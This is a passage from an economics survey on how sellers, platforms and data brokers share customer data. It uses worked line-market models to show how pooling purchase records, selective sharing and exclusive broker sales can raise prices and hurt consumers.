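B's willingness to share for free is therefore a warning sign. Sharing a customer's location never increases what B earns from her directly. If A's list price does not rise, B cannot earn more from anyone else either, so it needs a payment to break even. A seller that profits from giving data to a direct competitor for free must therefore be gaining from a higher list price. This inference assumes full coverage and that the gift has no other purpose, such as improving the rival's product. It does not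 apply to swaps, since each seller receives data in return.

*The Source of Data Value* proposes that a platform sharing data with sellers cap list prices at the level they would have had without data. In its model, the platform offers data to both sellers, and customers decide whether to disclose theirs. Those who stay anonymous tend to be strongly attached to one seller. In one equilibrium, list prices rise even though every customer was already buying, and consumers as a group lose. With the cap, every customer is at least as well off as before, because she can still buy anonymously at no more than the old list price.

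A cap of 0.50 on A's list price would have the same effect on the line if A also had to let every customer buy at that price. Each customer would get a surplus of at least v − 0.50 − θ, the same as without sharing, and the sellers could then do no better than to share [1/4, 3/8). Both requirements are necessary, because under the cap alone A could steer its loyal customers to personal prices of up to 1.00. If customers had the right to buy at the list price but there were no cap, A could raise that price to 1.00 or more, as happens when steering is banned in the model of Choe and colleagues.

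*The Source of Data Value* leaves open how a regulator would determine what the list price would have been without the data. A's price before the deal is a reasonable estimate immediately afterward, but it becomes less reliable as costs and customers' tastes change.

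## Agreeing in advance to pool purchase records

In the models so far, Seller B has its data from the start. But sellers often learn about customers by selling to them, and the prospect of getting that data affects how hard they compete for the sale. *Behavior-Based Personalized Pricing* (Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay, 2022) studies two sellers that can agree, before either has any data, to pool whatever they learn. The agreement benefits both sellers and leaves every customer worse off.

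### Two periods

The same customers buy one unit in each of two periods. At first neither seller can identify anyone, so each charges everyone a list price. Each seller then learns the locations of the customers who bought from it. In the second period, each seller makes personalized offers to its own previous customers and sets a list price for everyone else. Economists call this list price a poaching price because it applies only to the rival's customers. As before, sellers announce list prices first and then make personalized offers.

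Before the first period, the sellers decide whether to pool all their records. They pool them only if both agree, and the agreement is binding. Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay exclude payments between the sellers because these could turn the agreement into a tool for collusion.

The figures below give both periods equal weight and again set t = 1 and v = 3. Travel cost in this model rises with the square of distance, but the extra cost of going to the farther shop is the same as before, so prices and profits do not change. Consumer surplus is higher by t/6 per period under every arrangement, so the differences between arrangements do not change either.

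### Competing for the first sale

Suppose there is no pool, and in the first period A sold to everyone to the left of z, where z is below 1/2. B cannot win back any of these customers, even at a price of zero, because they are all closer to A. But A can win some of B's customers, those between z and the middle. At a poaching price of p it attracts people as far as 1/2 − p/2, so it maximizes

p × (1/2 − p/2 − z),

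which gives p = 1/2 − z. If B had sold to everybody, z would be zero and A would charge 0.50, as in the no-sharing baseline.

If B wins more customers in the first period, A's poaching price is higher and B can charge more to the customers it recognizes. B's second-period profit is (3/4 − z/2)², which rises by 3/4 − z/2 for each additional customer. B is therefore willing to give up a lot of first-period revenue to win more customers.

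Customers also consider second-period prices when they choose where to buy first. If a customer close to A buys there first, she reveals how much she likes its product, and A charges her 1 − 2θ the next time. If she starts at B, A doesn't recognize her, and she can buy from A at the poaching price p. Over both periods, starting at A costs her pA − pB − p more than starting at B, where pA and pB are the first-period prices. This difference doesn't depend on her location because the travel cost she saves by going to A first equals the personal price A later charges her.

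The market therefore settles where pA − pB equals the poaching price, or

z = 1/2 − (pA − pB).

With no second period, only half of the price difference would count. Looking ahead thus doubles the number of customers a price cut attracts.

The sellers' best first-period prices are pA = 2z − 1/2 and pB = 1/4 − z/2. Together with the equation for z, these give z = 5/14, so A charges 3/14 and B charges 1/14. Both would charge 1.00 if there were no later sales. The prices can also be reversed, with A charging 1/14 and B charging 3/14. An even split is not stable, because a seller that wins more than half the market can charge its recognized customers more later.

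### What the pool changes

If the sellers agree to pool their records, both will know every customer's location in the second period, whoever made the first sale. A sale then brings no exclusive data, so the sellers have no reason to cut first-period prices to get it. Customers can't improve their second-period offers by choosing a particular seller in the first. First-period prices are therefore the same as in an ordinary market without data, and second-period prices are the same as under full sharing.

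| | No pool | Pool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period prices, A and B | 0.21, 0.07 | 1.00, 1.00 | +0.79, +0.93 |
| First-period profits, A and B | 0.077, 0.046 | 0.50, 0.50 | +0.423, +0.454 |
| First-period consumer surplus | 2.774 | 1.917 | −0.857 |
| Second-period profits, A and B | 0.240, 0.327 | 0.25, 0.25 | +0.010, −0.077 |
| Second-period consumer surplus | 2.345 | 2.417 | +0.071 |
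| A's total profit | 0.316 | 0.75 | +0.434 |
| B's total profit | 0.372 | 0.75 | +0.378 |
| Total consumer surplus | 5.119 | 4.333 | −0.786 |
| Total surplus | 5.808 | 5.833 | +0.026 |

Each seller earns 3t/4 with the pool. Without it, A earns 31t/98 and B earns 73t/196. Pooling reduces consumer surplus over the two periods from 2v − 37t/42 to 2v − 5t/3.

Pooling does make the second period more competitive. It lets A offer each of B's customers a price of zero instead of its poaching price of 0.14, so customers in B's half of the line pay 0.14 less. But the average gain in the second period is only a twelfth of the loss in the first.

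Over the two periods combined, every customer on the line loses the same amount, 11t/14, or about 0.79. B's loyal customers, for example, pay 0.93 more in the first period and 0.14 less in the second, while A's pay 0.79 more in the first and the same as before in the second.

Total surplus rises because everyone now buys from the nearer seller in both periods. Four fifths of the saving in travel comes from the first period, when, without pooling, B's aggressive price draws in customers who live nearer to A. Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay attribute the rise in surplus partly to less poaching, but in their equilibrium the poached customers, those between 5/14 and 3/7, return to the nearer seller.

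In the one-period model, the informed seller rejects full sharing because it loses profit and gets nothing in return. Under an advance agreement, B also loses profit once the sellers use the data, but it has already earned 0.454 more in the first period. Someone who looked only at prices after the sellers pooled their records would conclude that the pool helped consumers.

### Why the agreement has to come first

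If the sellers wait until the end of the first period to decide, they don't pool their data. By then B has the larger customer base and expects to earn 0.327 if it keeps its records private and 0.25 if it pools them. A would gain only 0.010 from pooling, so it couldn't compensate B even if payments were possible. Both sellers foresee this, so they compete for the first sale as hard as they would if pooling were impossible.

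Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay argue more generally that the sellers' joint second-period profit is never lower without pooling than with it, so at least one seller has no reason to agree to pool.

A binding promise matters mainly because it stops a seller from cutting its first-period price, winning more than half the market and then keeping its records to itself. If sellers could withdraw, the threat of this would bring back the competition that the pool is meant to remove. If they split the first-period market equally, neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because both poaching prices would be zero and second-period profits would be 0.25 with or without a pool.

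Banks that join an open banking scheme commit to sharing records they have not yet collected, which fits the model's timing. A company that joins a database cooperative to get records the other members already hold is closer to the case where sellers decide late, in which the model gives no reason to expect softer competition.

### How large the effect is

The result also depends on every customer buying in the first period. If v is below t, some people in the middle of the line buy nothing at first. Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay show that pooling then doesn't raise the sellers' profits, provided customers don't look ahead. With v = 0.9, pooling raises the first-period price only from 0.469 to 0.475, because customers would not pay much more. It still makes second-period competition tougher, so each seller's total profit falls from 0.49 to 0.45. The paper's main result assumes that v is above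 3t/2, and the paper doesn't cover values of v between t and 3t/2.

With full coverage, the sellers gain from pooling at any discount rate, but the size of the effect varies widely. If customers ignore the second period when choosing where to buy first, A charges 0.77 and B charges 0.62 without a pool. Competition for data still lowers prices, but much less than when customers look ahead.

A change in customers' tastes between periods matters even more. Suppose a share η of customers move to a new random location before the second period, and a seller can see the new locations of the customers in its records. Each seller can then win some of its rival's customers at a poaching price of 0.50, so it has no reason to charge less. This lets the rival charge its own customers more. Keeping records private therefore becomes much more profitable in the second period, and sellers would give up that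 profit by pooling.

In this version, the formulas in *Behavior-Based Personalized Pricing* imply that each seller gains only ηt/8 from pooling. Consumers lose 3ηt/16 over the two periods.

| Customers | Sellers' gains from pooling | Consumers' total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Look ahead, fixed tastes | 0.434 and 0.378 | 0.786 |
| Don't look ahead, fixed tastes | 0.178 and 0.105 | 0.275 |
| Don't look ahead, one in ten changes taste | 0.013 each | 0.019 |
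| Don't look ahead, all change taste | 0.125 each | 0.188 |

Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay present changing tastes as a case where their result holds. Sellers still choose to pool their records, but when a tenth of customers change their tastes, the harm to consumers almost disappears. The large losses in the main example therefore occur only if customers have stable tastes and plan ahead.

Other changes matter less. The sellers still pool, and consumers still lose, if one seller has higher production costs. The same is true if the second period counts for up to one and a half times as much as the first, which is a rough way to represent a longer future.

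Pooling purchase records has no effect if sellers can only charge one price to their own previous customers and another to everyone else. When there are two sellers and every consumer buys from one of them, anyone missing from one seller's records must be in the other's, so neither learns anything from pooling. Each seller then earns about 0.94 over the two periods, more than the 0.75 it earns with pooled records and personalized prices. Consumers are worse off with the cruder prices according to the paper's formulas, although the paper states that they are better off. The formulas give a consumer surplus of 3.89 with the cruder prices, compared with 4.33 with pooled records and personalized prices.

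### Sharing records after the first sale

Sellers may still want to exchange existing records if these reveal something other than a customer's location. *Customer Information Sharing* (Kim and Choi, 2007) considers products that some customers treat as alternatives and others use together. A traveler might rent a car instead of flying, or fly and then rent a car on arrival. One seller's records don't show which kind of customer she is, but combined records do, because customers who use the products together buy both, while the others buy only one.

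Without this information, each seller sets a price between those it would charge each group separately. Sharing lets sellers charge each group its own price. If the price is higher for customers who choose between the products, sharing raises both sellers' profits. These customers then pay more, while those who use the products together pay less.

The lower price for the second group also helps the sellers, because independent sellers of products used together tend to charge so much that they reduce their own profits. In one example, each charges 1/3, but both would earn more if they each charged 1/4. The sellers generally prefer not to share data if the lower price would instead go to customers who choose between the products.

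Kim and Choi prove this only for second-period profits and expect it to hold over both periods under some further conditions. The abstract of the 2010 published version of *Customer Information Sharing* has the same main conclusion. A ban on sharing would hurt some customers in this model because their interests conflict, whereas it would help all customers in the main example of Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay.

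De Nijs (2017), in *Behavior-based price discrimination and customer information sharing*, finds that one seller may give its customers' identities to another between the model's two periods, raising profits at customers' expense. The model has three unequal sellers, which charge different prices to different groups of customers. A customer missing from one seller's records could have bought from either of the other two, so a list of names is informative even without personalized prices.

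However, sellers in these models do not usually agree to share data after the first sale. In Shy and Stenbacka's *Investment in Customer Recognition and Information Exchange*, customers face switching costs, and not sharing is an equilibrium. Consumers already lose from the sellers having the data, and they would lose more if the sellers shared it.

### Later work on the same mechanism

Two later papers find that arrangements that increase competition for known customers can weaken competition to acquire them. In *Should Price Data Be Shared?*, Gong and Li let sellers share the prices customers paid in the first period. A customer who buys at a high price then gets better offers in the second period, because both sellers compete harder for her. She is therefore less put off by a high first-period price, and sellers raise it. If sellers can decide beforehand whether to share, both always do.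 Their profits can rise by up to 36 percent, while consumers lose.

Cong and Matsushima (2026), in *The Effects of Personal Data Management on Competition and Welfare*, reach a similar result without any agreement between sellers. In their model, companies collect data in one market, such as smartwatches, and use it to personalize prices in another, such as health insurance. If customers have the right to transfer their data to a rival, a right meant to increase competition, most of them use it, and the companies compete fiercely for them in the second market. The data is then worth less to the company that collected it, so companies compete less for customers in the first market and their total profits rise.

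## Sharing data on price sensitivity, loyalty or product quality

In most of the models discussed so far, shared records reveal a customer's location, and therefore which seller she prefers. Customer data can also show how readily she switches to save money, the most she would pay, or which product would suit her. Sellers' reasons for sharing data and the effects on customers depend on which of these the data reveals.

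### Price sensitivity

In *Targeted pricing and customer data sharing among rivals*, Jentzsch, Sapi and Suleymanova (2013) give each customer on the line her own travel cost and location. A customer with a low travel cost is price-sensitive, because a small discount will send her to the farther shop. A customer at θ with travel cost t is willing to pay t(1 − 2θ) more for A's product than for B's, so a seller needs to know both θ and t to work out how much it can charge her.

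They find that sellers share only data on travel costs, and that this most likely harms consumers. The calculations below come from an earlier version, *Joint Customer Data Acquisition and Sharing among Rivals* (2010). In its model, customers' locations and travel costs are evenly spread and unrelated to each other. A seller has each type of data about all customers or none, and one seller can pay the other. If one seller has less data, it sets its prices first.

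Suppose travel costs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. B knows customers' locations and travel costs, while A knows only their locations. Customers at 0.2 prefer A's product by between 0.60 and 1.20, but A can't tell them apart, so it must charge them all the same price. At 0.60, A keeps all of them even if B offers its product for free. At a higher price p, A can count on keeping only a share 2 − p/0.6 of them, and its revenue, p × (2 − p/0.6), is lower. A therefore charges 0.60, the amount by which its least attached customers at that location prefer its product.

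If B shares the travel costs, A can charge each of these customers her own maximum, between 0.60 and 1.20, and still keep her. The same happens throughout A's half of the line, while prices in B's half stay the same. A's profit rises from 0.25 to 0.375, B's stays at 0.375, and consumers lose the 0.125 that A gains. No customer benefits. (The 2010 paper prints a different formula for consumer surplus before sharing, but its own profits and total surplus imply this loss.)

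If A starts with no data, its list price is 0.72. Once it knows each customer's travel cost, it charges her half that amount, between 0.50 and 1.00. B still leaves its own customers as well off as they would be buying from A, so every customer's surplus depends on the price A offers her. Customers with travel costs above 1.44 lose and the others gain. A's average price rises to 0.75, and both sellers earn slightly more, so B would share this data for free.

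| Travel costs | What A knows already | Joint profit without sharing | Joint profit if B shares travel costs | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Locations | 0.625 | 0.750 | −0.125 |
| 1 to 2 | Nothing | 1.006 | 1.031 | −0.029 |
| 0 to 1 | Locations | 0.219 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | Nothing | 0.37 | 0.34 | +0.03 |

The last two rows describe a market where some customers have almost no preference between the products. If A knows nothing, it ignores these customers and sets a list price of 0.28 for its more loyal ones. Travel-cost data would lower its average price to 0.25. Consumers would gain but the sellers would lose, so the sellers don't share the data.

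If A knows customers' locations, sharing data on their travel costs leaves consumers as a group no better or worse off, but some gain and others lose. At location 0.2, a customer with a travel cost of 0.9 pays A 0.54 instead of 0.30. A customer there with a travel cost of 0.1 switches from B to A and is 0.24 better off. Jentzsch and colleagues call this outcome Pareto-optimal, but only because they count consumers as a single group.

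The gains and losses cancel out only if the lowest travel cost is zero. A's pricing formula implies that consumers lose an eighth of the lowest travel cost when the highest is at least twice the lowest. Sharing data with a seller that already knows consumers' locations therefore harms consumers whenever the lowest travel cost is above zero, meaning that everyone has at least some preference.

Data on customers' travel costs can raise sellers' profits because both sellers want to charge the same people more. Stole expects price discrimination to raise industry profit under this condition. When travel costs range from 1 to 2, two sellers that know only travel costs jointly earn 1.50, compared with 1.44 if they have no data and 0.50 if they know only locations. Location data lowers their profits because one seller's best customers are the other's worst.

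These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that sellers must share all locations or none, which is the only reason they never share locations in this model. They can gain a great deal by sharing selected locations. The second is the order in which sellers set prices. If B knows only travel costs and A knows nothing, sharing reduces joint profit from about 1.95 to 1.50 when A sets its price first. Jentzsch and colleagues note that B would share the same data if both sellers set prices at the same time.

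### Loyalty data between unequal sellers

In *Customer information sharing among rival firms*, Liu and Serfes (2006) ask whether rivals would share customer data and what a ban on sharing would do. As Jentzsch and colleagues describe the model, two sellers each charge a single price in the first period, learn about customers, and set personalized prices in the second. The sellers share data only if one has a sufficiently larger customer base, and then the smaller seller gives its data to the larger one.

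Customers may disagree about which seller's product is better, or they may all agree that one is better. According to Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, Liu and Serfes find that sellers want to share data on customers' loyalty only when customers disagree, and that this sharing harms consumers. A ban on this sharing would then protect them.

It is less clear whether unequal market shares make sharing attractive. Chen, Narasimhan and Zhang (2001), cited by Jentzsch and colleagues, find that sellers share data only when their market shares are fairly similar and they are not very good at targeting customers. In Jentzsch and colleagues' own model, sharing can be profitable even when market shares are equal. Regulators therefore can't rely on market shares alone to predict which sellers will share data.

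### When sellers recognize only some customers

Belleflamme, Lam and Vergote (2020), in *Competitive Imperfect Price Discrimination and Market Power*, assume that each seller recognizes a customer only with some probability, whereas in the models above a seller that has data on her always does. A seller that recognizes her learns the most she would pay. Each seller shows her only one price, and because the products are identical, she buys from the seller with the lower price. The sellers set list prices before personalized ones.

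Sellers of identical products normally undercut each other until the price equals the cost of production. This still happens if only one seller can recognize customers or if both recognize exactly the same ones. Prices stay above cost if both can recognize customers but one recognizes more of them.

Suppose A recognizes half of the customers B recognizes, and no others, and A's list price is 0.60. When B recognizes a customer who would pay 0.60, there is a 50% chance that A doesn't recognize her and offers her its list price. B wins her in that case if it also offers 0.60, so that offer earns B at least 0.30 on average. B therefore has no reason to offer her less than 0.30, so A can also earn about 0.30 from each customer it recognizes.

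A higher list price at A lets both sellers earn more from the customers they recognize. A therefore keeps its list price above cost, even though this helps B win customers whom A doesn't recognize. If A recognized nobody, it would have no reason to do this, and competition would drive its list price down to cost.

When only one seller has data, it can therefore gain by sharing some of it, but not all, with its rival. Consumers lose because they previously paid no more than cost. Sharing all the data would leave prices at cost.

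Once both sellers recognize different sets of customers, the effect of further data is less clear. Belleflamme and colleagues find that list and personalized prices rise when both sellers get better at recognizing customers. But some people who would not have paid the list price now receive an offer they can afford, and their gains can outweigh the other customers' losses.

Prices would return to cost if customers could always buy at the list price, or if sellers set all their prices at once. In Choe and colleagues' model, by contrast, letting customers buy at the list price made them worse off. The products in that model differ, so a seller can set a high list price and still keep its loyal customers.

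### Two kinds of preference

*The Effects of Personal Information on Competition* (Clavorà Braulin, 2023) replaces the line with a square. Customers have two separate preferences, such as brand and design, and the sellers are at opposite corners. A customer's travel cost is the sum of her distances along the two sides. The sellers may know neither preference, one of them, or both.

Houba and Motchenkova (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Privacy*, give price formulas for the same market. With t = 1, v = 3 and equally good sellers, they imply:

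| What both sellers know | Each seller's profit | Average price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither preference | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| The same one of the two | 0.52 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Both preferences | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Profit is highest in the middle row, a pattern that Clavorà Braulin called hump-shaped in a 2021 version of the paper. Sellers that know one preference can set a different price for each group of customers who share it. A charges 1.33 to the group closest to it on this preference and sells to two thirds of them, earning 0.89 per customer in the group. It charges 0.67 to the group closest to B and sells to one third, earning 0.22 per customer in the group. Its average across these two groups is 0.56, compared with 0.50 if it charged everyone 1.00. Its average across all groups is 0.52.

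When the sellers don't know one of a customer's two preferences, competition is limited because neither can target an offer to an individual customer. If they know both, they compete for each customer separately, as they do under full sharing on the line.

Consumers as a group do worst in the middle row. They pay slightly more on average, and more of them buy from the seller that suits them less. Clavorà Braulin finds that consumers overall prefer sellers to know either everything or nothing, though some individuals gain and others lose from any change.

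These figures imply that two sellers that know the same preference would refuse to exchange data on the other preference, although consumers would gain 0.41 from the exchange. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz report that profits are also higher than at either extreme when each seller knows a different preference. Those sellers would therefore refuse a complete exchange too.

The pattern depends on the sellers being fairly equal. Houba and Motchenkova let one seller have a better product or lower costs. If that advantage is worth more than about 0.22, the sellers jointly earn more when they know neither preference than when they know one. Above 1.49, they earn the most when they know both. Consumers' ranking also changes. If the advantage is above 1.36, they are best off when sellers know only one preference. In markets with one dominant seller, extra data sharing may therefore be profitable and harmful.

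### Data that improves the product

Sellers can also use data to decide what to offer a customer instead of what to charge her. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies companies that use data to predict customers' tastes or target advertising. Better predictions benefit customers and raise the companies' joint profit, but the companies still have to agree on how to divide the added profit.

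Colin-Mourre and colleagues show why dividing it is difficult. In their model of companies that pool training data, a company's precision is the probability that a visiting customer accepts its offer. Precision increases with the amount of data the company has, and customers are more likely to visit a more precise company. A company's profit is its share of visitors multiplied by its precision.

Suppose a larger company has a precision of 0.40 and a smaller one 0.20, visitors divide in proportion to precision, and pooling all the data would allow a precision of 0.44:

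| | Precision | Larger company's profit | Smaller company's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 33% |
| Equal percentage gains | 0.44 and 0.22 | 0.293 | 0.073 | 37% |
| Full pooling | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 44% |

The larger company would reject full pooling because it would lose too many visitors. Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose giving the larger company all the data and the smaller one just enough to raise its precision by the same percentage as the larger one's. Market shares then stay the same and both companies' profits rise by a tenth.

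The model leaves out consumer surplus, but if customers benefit from the offers they accept, both kinds of sharing help them, and full pooling helps them most. The conflict here is over how much data to share, while with personalized prices it can be over whether to share any.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested their rule on bookings from the travel website Expedia. They trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book and divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary companies. Sharing raised every company's profit by 8 to 68 percent, with the largest gains when predictions were difficult and the companies had similar amounts of data. If the other companies were honest, a company could gain at most 0.04 percent by understating how much data it had.

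The test measures prediction accuracy on real bookings, but the profit estimates depend on the model's assumption about how customers choose between companies. The model also assumes that companies' data differ only in quantity, and it ignores how sharing affects companies' ability to attract customers later.

In both *Coopetition Against an Amazon* and the model of Colin-Mourre and colleagues, companies cannot use shared data to set prices. This assumption fits a website that recommends hotels, because the hotels set their own rates. But a shop that chooses both its recommendations and its prices could use the shared data for both.

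The line model can be used to estimate roughly how much quality would have to improve to make up for higher prices. When B shares data for free under the rule of Choe and colleagues, consumers lose 0.37. To offset this, the data would have to make both products worth 0.37 more to every customer, an increase of about an eighth. If B shares data on all of A's half and A sets the highest list price considered earlier, the products would have to be worth 1.75 more, because B captures half of any improvement.

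## Platforms and data brokers that choose which sellers see the data

So far, seller B has competed with A for every customer and gained nothing when A made a sale. An online marketplace that also sells its own products collects a fee on its rival's sales. A data broker sells nothing to consumers and cares only about what sellers will pay for data. Both therefore have different reasons than B to share data, and they often share data about different customers.

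### A fee on the rival's sales

Choe and colleagues extend their model of free sharing by letting B charge A a fixed fee, k, for each unit A sells. B would otherwise offer its product for free to win a customer close to A, but now it earns k when she buys from A, so it never charges less than k. A can then add the whole fee to its prices without losing any customers. A's higher list price lets B charge its own customers k more.

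Every price therefore rises by k, while A's profit and both sellers' market shares stay the same. B collects the extra k from every customer, either as a fee or in its own price. With k at 0.20 and no sharing, A's list price is 0.70 and consumer surplus falls from 2.00 to 1.80. B chooses which data to share to maximize its own profit, and adding a constant to that profit doesn't change the choice, so B still shares roughly [0.03, 0.29]. This lowers consumer surplus further, to about 1.43. The fee is fixed in the model, although B would gain by raising it as long as everyone kept buying.

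*Data Sharing and Collusion on Hybrid Platforms* (Mi, 2025) uses a percentage fee instead, which has a similar effect when the platform also sells. Under full sharing and a 15 percent fee, the customer at 0.1 would pay seller A 0.94 instead of 0.80, and A would keep 0.80 after the fee.

### Data and tacit collusion

A percentage fee gives the platform an interest in high prices throughout the market, including prices that sellers keep high by colluding. Sellers can collude tacitly, without an explicit agreement, when each charges a high price as long as the other does and expects a price war if it undercuts the other.

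Mi models this as a game that repeats forever, with new customers in each period. The platform sets its fee and shares either all its data or none. The sellers then set all their prices simultaneously. If one undercuts the other, they compete in every later period, and the platform raises its fee until an independent seller earns only what it could earn elsewhere. In the figures below, that outside profit is 0.10.

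Suppose both sellers have all the data. When they collude, each sells to its own half of the line and charges every customer the product's full value to her minus her travel cost. This earns each seller 1.375 before the fee. A seller that cheats can undercut the other's price to every customer and earn 2.50, but only once. Cheating doesn't pay if a dollar of profit next period is worth at least δ dollars to the seller today, where

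δ = (profit from cheating − profit from colluding) / (profit from cheating − profit afterwards).

Here δ is 1.125/2.40, or 0.47. A lower threshold means that less patient sellers can collude. Mi's formulas give these results when the fee during collusion is close to zero:

| | Platform only hosts, no sharing | Platform only hosts, full sharing | Platform also sells, no sharing | Platform also sells, full sharing |
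|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit from colluding | 1.25 | 1.375 | 0.89 | 1.375 |
| A's profit from cheating | 1.53 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| A's threshold δ | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Consumer surplus if sellers collude | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus if sellers compete | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.26 |

When the platform only hosts the sellers, sharing data makes collusion harder. Without data, colluding sellers charge everyone 2.50. A seller that wants the other's customers must also cut the price for its own, so it gains only 0.28 by cheating. With data, it can offer a lower price only to the other's customers and still charge its own the full amount.

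When the platform also sells, sharing makes collusion easier. If the platform, B, keeps the data to itself, A has to charge a single price, and joint profit is highest when A serves only the third of the line nearest to it. A then earns little from colluding and is tempted to cheat. Sharing lets A sell to its whole half at personalized prices, so it has more to lose from a price war. Allowing for cheating by the platform as well changes the last two thresholds only slightly, to about 0.60 and 0.48.

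Selective sharing can make A even more willing to collude. Mi finds that sharing data on customers in [1/3, 1/2], the part of A's half that A would otherwise give up, does this best. A's threshold then falls to about 0.39. A earns nearly as much from colluding as under full sharing, but to cheat it must still cut a single price that applies to most of the line.

Mi's formal results assume that v is above 3.5t, but Mi notes that they hold down to 2t. They also hold when consumers face small privacy costs and when punishments for cheating are harsher. The results depend more on two other assumptions.

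When sellers compete in this model, the platform takes between 60 and 95 percent of an independent seller's revenue, whereas Amazon's US schedule lists 15 percent for several large product categories. The result for a platform that only hosts does not depend on such fees. If the sellers went back to competing without any fee, the thresholds would be 0.27 without data and 0.50 with it. Thisse and Vives left open whether personalized pricing helps or hinders collusion. When sellers are located along a line, it hinders collusion, because the stronger temptation to cheat outweighs the harsher price war.

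The result for a platform that also sells depends on the second assumption, that the sellers set all their prices at once. If B could see A's list price before making its own offers, as in the no-sharing baseline, only B could cheat. A could not cheat by cutting its list price, because B would respond before A won any of B's customers. With no fee, the threshold would be about 0.35 without sharing and 0.50 with it, so sharing would make collusion harder here too.

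### Would a ban on sharing help?

Mi argues that a blanket ban on sharing could be ineffective or even harm consumers, and suggests that regulators judge each platform by whether it also sells. A ban could harm consumers when the platform only hosts sellers. If the sellers' patience is between 0.20 and 0.47, they can collude without the data but not with it, so taking the data away would reduce consumer surplus from 2.25 to 0.25.

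But Mi also finds that the platform would not choose to share data with moderately patient sellers. It earns a percentage of their revenue, so it prefers to keep the data and let them collude. In the worked example, the platform shares data only when the sellers' patience exceeds about 0.58. They then collude with or without the data, and a ban on sharing would raise consumer surplus from zero to 0.25. A ban therefore harms consumers only if the platform has another reason to share, such as a legal duty or a wish to attract sellers. In this model, when sellers are moderately patient, the case for requiring a hosting platform to share is stronger than the case for letting it decide.

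In Mi's model, a ban on data sharing helps consumers when the platform also sells. If the sellers' patience is between 0.48 and 0.60, they can collude only with shared data, so a ban would raise consumer surplus from zero to 0.50. Consumers still do poorly under competition because seller A sells to the whole line at a price of 2.00, and the platform collects 95 percent of A's revenue instead of undercutting A.

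### A broker that sells to one seller

Suppose neither seller has any data at first, and a broker that knows every customer's location tries to maximize its revenue from selling that data. The amount a seller will pay depends on what happens if it doesn't buy.

In *The value of personal information in online markets with endogenous privacy* (2019), the published version of their 2017 paper, Montes, Sand-Zantman and Valletti find that a broker selling its data as a single block earns the most by selling to only one seller. On the line, a seller that alone has the data earns 0.5625, and its uninformed rival earns 0.125. If each seller expects the other to get the data if it doesn't, each will pay up to the difference, 0.4375. If the broker sold to both, each would earn 0.25 with the data and 0.125 without it, so the broker would receive only 0.125 from each, or 0.25 in total.

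An exclusive sale of the data leaves consumers with a surplus of 2.00, compared with 2.25 if both sellers buy it. Montes and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to focus on discouraging exclusive deals.

### A broker that withholds data

The broker can earn more by withholding data on some customers. Bounie, Dubus and Waelbroeck (2021) show in *Selling strategic information in digital competitive markets* that it sells data on the customers who will pay most for the product of the seller that buys the data, and withholds the rest to soften competition. Dubus's doctoral thesis, *Strategic information and competition in digital markets* (2019), contains a version of the model in which the broker again sells to one seller. As in the earlier models, sellers set list prices before personalized ones.

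If the data reveals exact locations, the formulas in the thesis imply that the broker sells B data on customers in the three sevenths of the line nearest to it, [0.57, 1]. B charges these customers individual prices between 0.86 and 1.71, and everyone else a list price of 0.43. With data on more customers, B could set more individual prices, but it would also lower its list price for the others. A would then cut its own list price, which limits what B can charge everyone. A's list price is 0.71 with the broker's selection, compared with 0.50 when B knows every location.

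| What the broker sells | Broker's revenue | A's profit | B's profit after payment | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| All data, to both sellers | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.25 |
| All data, to B only | 0.44 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.00 |
| Data on [0.57, 1], to B only | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.125 | 1.83 |

When B gives its own data to A, it withholds the locations of A's most loyal customers to keep A's list price high. The broker does the opposite and sells B the locations of B's own most loyal customers. Consumers do better than they would if the sellers had no data, because the sale still makes the sellers compete harder, but worse than if the broker sold everything. The customers closest to B pay more than the 1.00 they would pay without data.

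The terms of the contract matter as much as the selection. In an earlier draft, *Selling Strategic Information in Digital Competitive Markets*, Bounie, Dubus and Waelbroeck (2018) assume that if a seller turns down an exclusive offer, the broker will not sell to its rival instead. Refusing then costs the seller much less, so exclusive data is worth only about 0.14, and the broker sells to both sellers. It sells each one data on the nearest 3/11 of the line, which earns the broker 0.18 and leaves consumers with 1.90. The draft rules out data that would help a seller poach customers from its rival's half. Without that restriction, the broker could earn 0.25 by selling all the data to both sellers, and consumers would get 2.25.

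The broker's method of sale also affects how much data it collects. Bounie, Dubus and Waelbroeck (2025), in *Collecting and selling consumer information*, find that take-it-or-leave-it offers give consumers more surplus than auctions but encourage the broker to collect more data. The version in Dubus's thesis had found that such offers minimize data collection, so the effect on privacy seems to depend on the details of the model. Dubus also finds that competition between brokers can lead them to collect and sell more data, which lowers prices for consumers but reduces their privacy.

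### Giving each seller only its own customers

An outside data holder that controls what both sellers know could harm consumers more than any of these brokers. Suppose it gives A data on customers in [0, 1/2] and B data on the rest. Each seller can then make personal offers only to its own customers, whose only alternative is the other seller's list price. If a few unidentified customers are spread evenly along the line, both list prices are 1.00. Each seller charges its own customers that price plus the travel cost they save by not switching, and earns about 0.75. Consumer surplus is about 1.25, compared with 1.75 in a market without data.

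With every customer identified, nobody would pay a list price. If both sellers set theirs at 2.50, each could charge its customers the full amount the product was worth to them, leaving consumers no surplus. As when B shares all of A's half, this extreme outcome depends on sellers choosing high list prices that earn them nothing directly.

The broker in Dubus's model leaves customers in the middle unidentified. Sellers compete for these customers through their list prices, which keeps list prices low. Withholding data therefore softens competition much less when the unidentified customers are the ones most willing to switch.

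### When a broker competes with an informed seller

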